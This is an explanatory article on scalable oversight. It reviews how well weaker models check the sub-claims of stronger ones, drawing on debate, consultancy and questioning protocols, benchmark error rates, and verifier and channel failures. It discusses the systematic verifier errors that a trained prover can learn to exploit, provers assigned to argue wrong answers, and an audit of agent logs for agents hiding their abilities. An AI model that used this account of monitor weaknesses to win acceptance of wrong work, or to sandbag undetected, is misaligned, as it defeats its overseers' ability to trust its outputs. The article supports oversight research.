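# How Reliably Weaker AI Models Can Check the Sub-Claims of Stronger Ones

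## What a weaker verifier is asked to do

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do themselves or lack the resources to check in full. In one approach, a weaker party, either a smaller AI model or a person with little time, questions the stronger model about its answer and then accepts or rejects the answer. The stronger model, which gives and defends the answer, is the *prover*, and the weaker party is the *verifier*.

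The reason for having a weaker model check a stronger one's work is often cost. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) considers a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and experts would have to read the whole document to produce a single training label. Similarly, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that goes through hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company broke. Another reason is trust. The strongest model is usually the one in doubt, and a second copy of it may share its faults, whereas a developer may have long experience with an older, smaller model. Sometimes no stronger checker exists, as with the most capable model in the world. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *On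 scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weak language models as stand-ins for people who will have to judge systems more capable than themselves.

### One wrong step in ten

Suppose a school asks a model how much each family still owes for a trip. The party consists of 120 pupils and 10 teachers. A 50-seat coach costs £310, entrance costs £7 per pupil and nothing for teachers, and lunch costs £4 a head. A grant covers £490, and each family has already paid £5. The prover answers £11 and gives ten steps:

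1. 120 + 10 = 130 people travel.
2. 130 people need three coaches.
3. The coaches cost 3 × £310 = £930.
4. Entrance costs 120 × £7 = £960.
5. Lunch costs 130 × £4 = £520.
6. Coaches and entrance come to £930 + £960 = £1,890.
7. Adding lunch gives £1,890 + £520 = £2,410.
8. The grant brings this down to £2,410 − £490 = £1,920.
9. Per pupil, that is £1,920 ÷ 120 = £16.
10. After the £5 already paid, each family owes £11.

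Step 4 is wrong because 120 × 7 is 840, and the correct final answer is £10. Each step is a *sub-claim*, a statement supporting the answer that is small enough to judge by itself. Steps 6 to 10 use the wrong figure but follow correctly from the steps before them, so a verifier that takes earlier steps as given will find exactly one false sub-claim. It can reject the answer with one multiplication, without planning the calculation.

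A verifier can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is accepting a false claim, such as step 4. *False rejection* is rejecting a true claim, for example by objecting to step 2 because 130 ÷ 50 is 2.6 and not 3. Both terms apply to whole answers as well as to sub-claims, and a verifier can be right at one level and wrong at the other. A verifier with time for only three steps, picked at random, will miss step 4 seven times in ten, and may then falsely accept £11 even if it judges all three steps correctly. If the trip had a parking fee that the prover left out, checking the arithmetic in every line would not reveal the omission. Two mistakes could also cancel and leave a right answer with false support. Whoever sets up the check has to decide in advance how to count accepting such an answer; Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, count it as an error if the aim is valid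 reasoning and not just a correct result.

An error rate describes how a verifier did on some set of cases, while *soundness* and *completeness* are guarantees. A protocol is sound if false claims are rarely accepted whatever the prover does, and complete if an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted. For debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Neither guarantee is much use alone, because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. A low error rate on a test does not establish soundness either. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of false answers, a prover may learn what those answers have in common and produce only answers of that kind.

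### Interactive proofs

The two guarantees come from theoretical computer science. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) broadens the notion of proof from the kind "written down in a book", whose writer has to answer every possible question in advance, to include the kind "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions at the crucial points. In this model, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has limited time but can flip coins and ask questions.

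Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with squares modulo *m*. A number is a square modulo *m* if it is the remainder when a perfect square is divided by *m*. Modulo 7, the numbers 1, 2 and 4 are squares, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. For a large *m* with unknown factors, they knew of no efficient way to tell whether a number is a square. Suppose the prover claims that *x* is not a square. The verifier picks a random number *r* (sharing no factor with *m*), secretly flips a coin, and sends the remainder of *r*² for heads or of *x* × *r*² for tails. The prover must say how the coin fell. If the claim is true, the heads message is a square and the tails message is not, so a powerful prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes ten rounds with probability 1/1,024, and twenty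 with probability of about one in a million.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff noted in the 1989 journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that such a verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works, and only has to trust its own coin flips.

The verifier also has to do its own steps without mistakes, such as squaring a number, remembering how the coin landed and comparing two symbols. A computer program can do this. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check correctly, which does not describe a person reviewing a language model's argument. It does not describe a weak model either. A weak model asked whether 120 × 7 is 960 will usually say no, but the theory assumes that it always will.

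Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a prover that gives an inadequate reply to a fair question and a verifier that checks an adequate reply wrongly. The first failure is a form of *channel noise*, which covers all faults in what reaches the verifier or in the record of its decision, including a text cut short or a program that misreads "reject" as "accept". The second is a *judgement error*, a wrong decision about material that arrived intact. Repetition can average out a *random error*, which varies from one run to the next, but not a *systematic error*, which recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up. The chance of 1/1,024 in the coin game depends on independent guesses in every round, so it does not apply when a verifier repeats the same systematic error across rounds.

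### Consultancy, debate and questioning

In *consultancy*, one model tries to convince the verifier of an answer, and nobody argues against it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate, at first with people as consultants. The consultant had read a science-fiction story, and the judge, who had not, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend, so half the time it was the wrong one. The judge asked questions, read the consultant's arguments and short verified quotations, and ended the session when ready. The design imitates a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model based on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful.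 Kenton and colleagues also ran *open consultancy*, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to justify itself.

*Debate* adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a judge (the verifier's name in debate) decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the school-trip case, the opponent would answer £10 and point to step 4. Debate can also quickly narrow a dispute about a long calculation. If the prover states the result after 1,024 steps and the value halfway, the opponent names the half that contains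 the lie, and after ten such halvings they disagree about a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the main theorems on interactive proofs cover tasks with exact mathematical definitions and fail once a task can call on human judgement as a black box, but that two competing provers make efficient checking possible again. This requires assuming that one of the two models argues for the truth, which Guan and colleagues would like to avoid.

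*Prover-verifier questioning* goes back to a single prover, which picks its own answer and states its sub-claims at the start. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have the prover give an answer, three to five sub-claims and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds most suspicious. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim, changing its answer if it has found a mistake, and the verifier decides again. In most of their two-model runs, twelve verifier turns without a verdict counted as a rejection. They look for *acceptance without revision*, where the verifier accepts and the prover never changed its answer under questioning, because a change suggests that the prover was unsure. They measure how often accepted answers are right and claim no formal soundness or completeness. Zhang and colleagues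 describe a stricter form, in which a person reviewing a conference schedule lists every requirement beforehand and draws one at random to check against the records. If the schedule breaks even one of *J* requirements, a correctly executed random check exposes a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, however clever the prover is. A question chosen because something looked suspicious may well be more likely to expose the violation, but that probability has no guaranteed minimum.

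### Why checking can be easier than solving

All of this assumes that judging a sub-claim takes less ability than producing the answer, which is often true. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose answers it can check quickly. Language models show some of the same advantage. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult mathematics problems, three models checked their own solutions, and on all but a few problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would only have matched its own share of correct steps, so these models could to some extent tell correct steps from incorrect ones. But they were checking their own work, and a weaker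 model checking a stronger one has less ability to draw on.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can draw two graphs, or networks of points and lines, that differ in structure by giving one of them an extra line, but deciding whether two large graphs are the same apart from their labels can be very hard. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses graph problems to argue that the easier way to check an answer depends on the task. Factual claims can be hard to check for a different reason. A verifier can test "120 × £7 = £960" by doing the multiplication, but without the price list it can't check "a coach costs £310" unless it already knows the price. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a stronger verifier helped on open-ended trivia questions, but on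 a multiple-choice knowledge exam a model of the same size from another family did just as well as the stronger one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them. Irving and colleagues conceded from the start that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to detect, and that the criticism of that flaw may itself be flawed.

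### Relying on an answer, and training on a verdict

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. Sometimes a person only wants to know whether to rely on one answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with a weak check that uses few resources and a strong one that uses many, such as inspection by a person. These systems can accept an answer, reject it or pass it to the strong check. A false acceptance is usually worse than a false rejection here, because it puts a wrong answer into use and erodes trust in the system, while a false rejection wastes time and computing.

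How strict the verifier should be depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss from relying on a wrong answer and *R* the loss from throwing away a right one. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* from accepting and *qR* from rejecting, so accepting is better only when *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *R*). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%. If relying on a wrong answer does twenty times as much damage as throwing away a right one, the threshold is about 95%. Where delay is the main danger, throwing away a right answer may be the worse error, which would put the threshold below 50%.

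In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The model produces many answers, the verifier passes or fails each, and the model shifts towards whatever passed. Every false acceptance then becomes what *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls an "exploitable shortcut". Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies, in which the verifiers included programs as well as models, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the kind of error involved. Random errors mainly slow the learning down. They multiply the useful signal by 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate), so rates of 20% each leave 0.6 of it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, which leaves only 0.2 of the signal. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards.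 In another experiment the errors followed a pattern, with the verifier wrongly accepting answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards.

When the errors are random, it is much less clear that false acceptances are worse than false rejections. *Rate or Fate?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that at *J* = 0.3 a model trained on programming tasks scored 14.6 when false acceptances dominated, 16.0 when false rejections did, and 20.8 with clean rewards. The gap is smaller in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where the best average reward was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the two rates swapped. The paper does not conclude from this difference that either kind of error is generally preferable.

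The harmful error in training is therefore a false acceptance that a model can learn to cause, which can become common even if it is rare at first. A model can cause one by persuading the verifier. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a weak judge finds a consultant equally convincing whether its chosen answer is right or wrong, training on the judge's verdicts may amplify wrong answers as well as right ones.

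## How accurately a weaker model judges a single sub-claim

A verifier can check the school-trip answer by deciding whether £11 is right, looking for the first wrong step, or judging one stated sub-claim, such as "entrance costs 120 × £7 = £960". Prover-verifier questioning relies mostly on judgements of single sub-claims, but many published tests score verdicts on whole answers. A verifier that rejects £11 only because it thinks two coaches would be enough gives the right verdict on the answer but misjudges steps 2 and 4.

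Each task has its own false acceptance rate, the share of false items the verifier accepts, and false rejection rate, the share of true items it rejects. Researchers don't label these errors consistently. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false negative when a verifier accepts a flawed proof, while *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term when a verifier rejects a valid one.

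### The same answers judged in three ways

*Hard2Verify* tests all three tasks on the same material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of 2025, wrote 200 answers to 80 problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Expert annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps right and 780 wrong, and only 42 answers had no wrong step. Each of 29 verifiers labelled the steps. For the whole-answer task, an answer counted as accepted if the verifier had accepted every step. To test whether a verifier could find the first wrong step, the researchers asked separately for its number.

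The table shows percentage error rates for five of the verifiers. A number such as 20B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | First wrong step not found | Error reported in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 37 | 21 |
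| gpt-oss-120B | 38 | 5 | 20 | 12 | 51 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 43 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 60 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62 | 7 | 42 | 2 | 77 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 2 | 84 | 2 | 99 | 2 |

All five verifiers accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than of wrong steps. A wrong answer contained about five wrong steps on average, and a verifier needed to object to only one of them to reject the answer. Finding the first wrong step was the hardest task, because the verifier had to give the exact number of that step.

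The annotators marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound, and the verifiers were told to do the same. By that rule, steps 4 and 6 to 10 of the school-trip answer are all wrong, so a verifier that overlooked the multiplication error in step 4 could wrongly accept all six. The 43% for gpt-oss-20B therefore covers both fresh errors and steps that are wrong only because of earlier ones, and the chance that it misses a fresh error in a single sub-claim could be higher or lower.

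The form of the question also matters. The researchers compared asking a verifier for the number of the first wrong step with asking it to label every step and taking the first one it labelled wrong. With labelling, *balanced accuracy* rose from 46% to 66% for gpt-oss-20B and from 52% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on right and on wrong items, so a verifier can't score well by approving everything. The researchers suggest that labelling each step forces a closer reading, though some weaker models gained little or nothing.

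Verifiers score much higher on an older test, *ProcessBench* (2024), which asks only for the first wrong step, on the ground that the correctness of later steps is debatable. It counts miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. Its 3,400 cases come mainly from competition mathematics, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), but the provers were weaker than those in *Hard2Verify* and most of the questions had a single short answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises lopsided verifiers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* and 2.5 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained specifically to score steps of mathematics, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. A good score on *ProcessBench* is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check a current model.

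### Single sentences in surgery, law and Lojban

Outside mathematics, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing models on stated sub-claims. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for each answer to two-option questions about surgery, American law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. At least two experts read every sentence and noted anything illogical, untrue or misleading. Five newer models then labelled each sentence correct or flawed. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of flawed sentences the model accepted, and the second is the percentage of correct sentences it rejected.

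| Verifier | Surgery (1,820 sentences) | Law (419) | Lojban (1,054) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.6 / 5.5 | 55.1 / 3.1 | 40.9 / 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 / 4.7 | 43.9 / 4.0 | 25.0 / 17.3 |
| o3-mini | 15.3 / 5.9 | 51.5 / 7.6 | 9.7 / 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 / 12.5 | 18.9 / 19.3 | 9.2 / 39.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.9 / 10.8 | 14.4 / 8.1 | 8.2 / 29.8 |
| Human experts | 10.3 / 8.5 | 18.4 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 1.2 |

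Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five overall, accepted about half of the flawed sentences in surgery and law and rejected very few correct ones. The ranking of the others changed with the subject. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest false acceptance rate in surgery but accepted more than half of the flawed sentences in law. The law figures are the least certain because they come from only ten questions. The 95% interval for o3-mini's false acceptance rate in law runs from 32% to 71%. Still, a developer can't assume that a verifier that does well in one field will do as well in another.

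These rates are probably lower than a weak verifier's would be in use, for two reasons related to the study's design. All five verifiers were newer than the two models whose arguments they judged, so the study hardly tested weaker models checking stronger ones. Recchia and colleagues also left out every sentence on which the experts disagreed, roughly a fifth of the total, and those may be the hardest to judge.

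Newer models narrowed the gap to the experts. In the conference version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added o3 and Claude Opus 4, among others. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the best model reached 0.903 on Lojban, compared with 0.921 for the expert. On surgery, the best model reached 0.936, compared with 0.940 for a majority vote of three clinicians.

### The verifier, the prover and the problem

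A weaker verifier is at a disadvantage because it has less knowledge and because the stronger model's mistakes are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied these two factors separately, though only for verdicts on whole answers. The study used 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, both to generate answers and to check them. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and an answer counted as right if its final result was right.

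False acceptances depended mainly on the prover. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every prover had made at least one mistake, so harder problems alone do not explain the difference. *Hard2Verify* reports a similar result for individual steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three provers.

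Problem difficulty mostly affected how often verifiers rejected correct answers. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the prover's. On hard problems their own solution is often wrong, which leads them to reject correct answers. This kind of mistake appeared in 39% of the false rejections on hard problems. The share of wrong answers that verifiers caught did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

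A verifier's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where more capable verifiers had steadily higher balanced accuracy. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the most capable verifiers. When the provers were strong, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifier helped little, because both missed most of the errors. This is discouraging for oversight, which needs weak verifiers to work on hard problems and with strong provers. Making the verifier somewhat stronger may not help much if the prover improves as well.

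More recent models do better, but the weaker ones still accept too many flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the large models', while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

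Kong and colleagues tested 2026 models on 888 mathematics proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. The smaller gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of the invalid proofs and rejected 5% of the valid ones. The proofs were hard to judge because the researchers had selected ones on which a 35-billion-parameter model gave different verdicts from one run to the next.

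Models that were better at writing proofs were not always better at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59% of the undergraduate problems and gpt-oss-120b about 20%, but they were almost equally lenient as verifiers, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of invalid proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems that the models both solved and checked, better solvers tended to reject a larger share of invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation fell to 0.21 for a score that also counted valid proofs wrongly rejected, because some of the best solvers rejected many valid proofs too.

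More time to reason or further training can improve a verifier without making it larger. In *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120B's combined score for single steps rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert assessments and a set of repaired proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, the share of invalid proofs it accepted fell from 48% to 23%, and the share of valid proofs it rejected fell from 24% to 19%. GPT-5.5 accepted 20% of the invalid proofs in that set but rejected 37% of the valid ones. So a smaller model can be the better checker in a field it has been specially trained for, though 94 proofs is a small test.

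### Errors on the page and errors of fact

For some errors, such as a contradiction between steps 3 and 7 of an argument or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, the text contains all the information a verifier needs to detect them. But a confident false statement of fact, such as a wrong coach price, may be consistent with the rest of the text, and the verifier then needs outside knowledge to detect it.

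Weak provers make more errors that are easy to see. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned from it consistently. A larger count, judged by another model, confirmed that surface errors became rarer as provers improved. Verifiers may approve so many wrong answers from strong provers because the text is fluent and orderly and has few obvious errors. The study did not vary style while keeping the error the same, so it does not establish how much fluency alone contributes.

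Verifiers also miss many errors that they could detect from the proof alone. Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in Kong and colleagues' test, 66% contained reasoning errors, including unjustified leaps and circular arguments, and 22% had structural faults such as an incomplete argument. *Hard2Verify* describes a prover that showed an equation held at one point and then treated it as true everywhere. The verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

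Weaker models are particularly bad at noticing omissions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with those of the stronger GPT-5.4 and found 13 errors by the smaller model. In ten of them, the smaller model had accepted a solution that left out an important step. GPT-5.4's verdicts were used as the reference, so its own mistakes could affect the count.

Naik and colleagues read through flawed proofs that verifiers had accepted and found two common patterns. In one, the verifier repeats the prover's faulty inference and declares it valid. In the other, it notices a gap, fills it with its own argument, and gives the prover credit. More specific instructions can counter both. One prompt asks the verifier to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs a concrete repair. When gpt-oss-120b was run with 12 such prompts on 140 flawed proofs, at least one run found the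 real mistake in nearly every proof. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the mistake in 108. It could evidently recognise most of these errors but didn't always do so.

Better instructions can't give a model facts it lacks. In *FindTheFlaws*, Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 15% of flawed solutions to university-level problems in mathematics and related subjects, but 76% of flawed answers to medical questions. Missing medical knowledge is a plausible reason, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The flaws in the first set were mostly inserted deliberately into correct solutions, while the medical flaws were GPT-4's own mistakes on questions the researchers chose because they were difficult for GPT-4. Even with medical training, individual clinicians accepted 56% of the flawed medical answers.

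A model can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 24% of the flawed medical answers but described the experts' objection in only 5%. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions to a set of graduate-level science questions and located the first error in 41%. The gap was small in the surgery test, where the models judged one sentence at a time. Llama flagged 48% of the flawed sentences and gave a reason matching the experts' for 45%. The gap was wide for Lojban sentences, with 59% flagged and 35% given a matching reason. Another language model decided whether the reasons matched, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

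This matters for protocols that act on the objection. If a verifier challenges step 2 of the school-trip answer, an honest prover will explain why 130 people need three coaches, and the mistake in step 4 will remain. Scoring only the verdict on the whole answer would still count the first rejection as a success, because the answer does contain a mistake.

### Too lenient or too strict

Most weak verifiers accept wrong steps more often than they reject correct ones. Among the verifiers in *Hard2Verify*, as overall performance declines, the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100% and the share of wrong steps caught falls towards zero. GPT-4.1, for example, rejected 2% of correct steps and accepted 86% of wrong ones.

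Weaker models can also reject too many correct answers. On the graduate-level science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 4% of flawed solutions but rejected 62% of correct ones. On the medical questions, it accepted 44% of flawed answers and rejected 6% of correct ones. The prompts for both sets included an instruction to look for subtle errors, so the instructions alone do not explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that the model rejected correct science solutions because they disagreed with its own wrong ones, as Zhou and colleagues found verifiers doing on hard problems.

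Strong models can also be strict because they treat customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections to this kind of excessive strictness. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that, on a set of 21 research-level proofs, verifiers with a direct prompt repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and also rejected valid ones over standard conventions that the text did not spell out.

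The wording of the prompt can change how often the same model accepts wrong proofs and rejects correct ones. When Naik and colleagues demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation, false acceptances fell close to zero for most models, but mainly because the models rejected more proofs overall, including many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27%. The researchers suspect that a verifier working through one step at a time overlooks parts of the proof that resolve an apparent problem.

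Checks on single sub-claims run the same risk. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which verifiers wrongly faulted a step because they had lost its context. A verifier shown only step 7 of the school-trip answer, "adding lunch gives £1,890 + £520 = £2,410", can check the addition but might object that nothing supports the £520, because it hasn't seen step 5.

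### How much a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged sub-claim is false depends not only on the verifier's two error rates but also on the *base rate*, the share of all sub-claims that are false. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 sub-claims, of which 50 are false. The verifier flags 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
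| False sub-claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| True sub-claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right, or 27%, so anyone who follows them up will spend nearly three-quarters of the effort on true statements. The verifier still removes most of the errors. Of the 870 sub-claims it accepts, 15 are false, or 1.7%, compared with 5% before the check. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because this verifier scores 89% while one that approved everything would score 95% and catch no errors.

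In general, let *p* be the share of sub-claims that are false, *d* the share of false ones that the verifier catches, and *f* the share of true ones that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, called *precision*, is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Precision exceeds one half only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 12.5% in the example. When false sub-claims are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching additional errors does. If the verifier caught 90% of the false sub-claims, 45 of 140 flags would be right, or 32%. If it still caught 70% but wrongly flagged only 2% of the true ones, 35 of 54 would be right, or 65%.

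A checker's flags are less likely to be right when errors are rare, and test sets can hide this because they usually contain many errors. In *Hard2Verify*, 42% of the steps were wrong, and 89% of gpt-oss-120B's flags on single steps were right. If only 5% of steps were wrong, and the model still missed wrong steps and flagged correct ones at the same rates, 37% of its flags would be right. Those rates might also change with a different prover or kind of problem.

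Language models already show low precision in practice. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* notes that they have found expert-confirmed errors in published papers, but that many of their other objections were mistaken. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), models looked for particular types of error in mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found most of the errors, but people had to filter out the false alarms.

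Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, met the same difficulty when they used models to search AI agents' activity logs for misconduct. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught about 80% of the cases where an agent hid its abilities. At those rates, if 10 logs in 1,000 contained such a case, the models would flag about 58 logs, and about 8 of those flags would be right. Hall and Thompson consider these auditors very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not suitable where catching nearly every case is essential.

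## How message faults and judgement errors combine into a verdict

Tests of single sub-claims normally give the verifier the complete text and record its answer correctly. In a running protocol, the prover may send a reply that doesn't address the question, software may cut out part of the text before the verifier reads it, or a program may misread the verifier's answer. These faults add to the verifier's own mistakes, and in a protocol that checks five sub-claims, they can make the verdict wrong at any of the five checks.

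"Channel noise" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Sedoc and colleagues write that language models operate "over a noisy channel", but they don't define the phrase. Gupta and Joshi use "verifier noise" for the checker's own wrong verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses "noise" for a judge giving different answers to an identical prompt. A more useful definition for calculating error rates limits channel noise to faults in the message or in the record of the verdict, and counts the verifier's own judgement errors separately. One way to tell them apart is to give the same verifier the complete material and read its output by hand. If the wrong result reliably disappears, channel noise was the cause.

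### Faults before and after the judgement

A prover's reply can be too incomplete or garbled to check. In two of Zhang and colleagues' tests with real models, 4 of 396 runs ended because software could not read the prover's reply after three attempts. The protocol recorded all four as rejections. Those rejections were correct because the prover had been told to defend wrong answers, but the same rule would reject a right answer if the prover's reply were unreadable.

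Verifiers don't always notice when a reply breaks off early. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared how five models scored 35 cut-off replies and 365 complete ones from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five gave the cut-off replies lower marks for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness (0.807 versus 0.781).

Software can also shorten the text before it reaches the verifier, which then can't find mistakes in the missing passages. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a model judged the work of AI agents but saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and any transcript longer than 12,000 characters lost its middle. A warning whenever text is cut helps only a little. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested such a warning, which by design caught every cut. Only a third of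 the flagged requests had lost the decisive evidence, so rejecting them all would have thrown out two usable requests for each unusable one. That ratio depended on the lengths of the test documents and would differ elsewhere.

When evidence is missing, a good verifier should decline to decide. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with items written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. A judge with 27 billion parameters gave a definite verdict on 21, of which 17 matched. A missing message therefore does not always produce a wrong result, possibly because the models already knew some of the facts.

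After the verifier decides, a program has to read its answer. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the program could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts, though it could read almost all of another's. Once the researchers required a fixed output format, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. Requiring such a format is therefore an easy remedy, but not every model follows one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that Gemini-Flash returned malformed output on 55 of 300 items, while three other judges always returned readable verdicts.

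Small models often have more trouble with output formats than large ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a simple text-matching program failed to extract models' answers to exam questions. On one exam, the failure rate fell from 14.5% for the smallest Gemma-3 model to 1.3% for the largest. The pattern has exceptions, such as two Apertus models, where the program failed on 12.3% of answers from the larger model and 4.5% from the smaller.

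Programs that compare a final answer with a reference can also misread the answer, for example by rejecting 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which tests four such checkers, records crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

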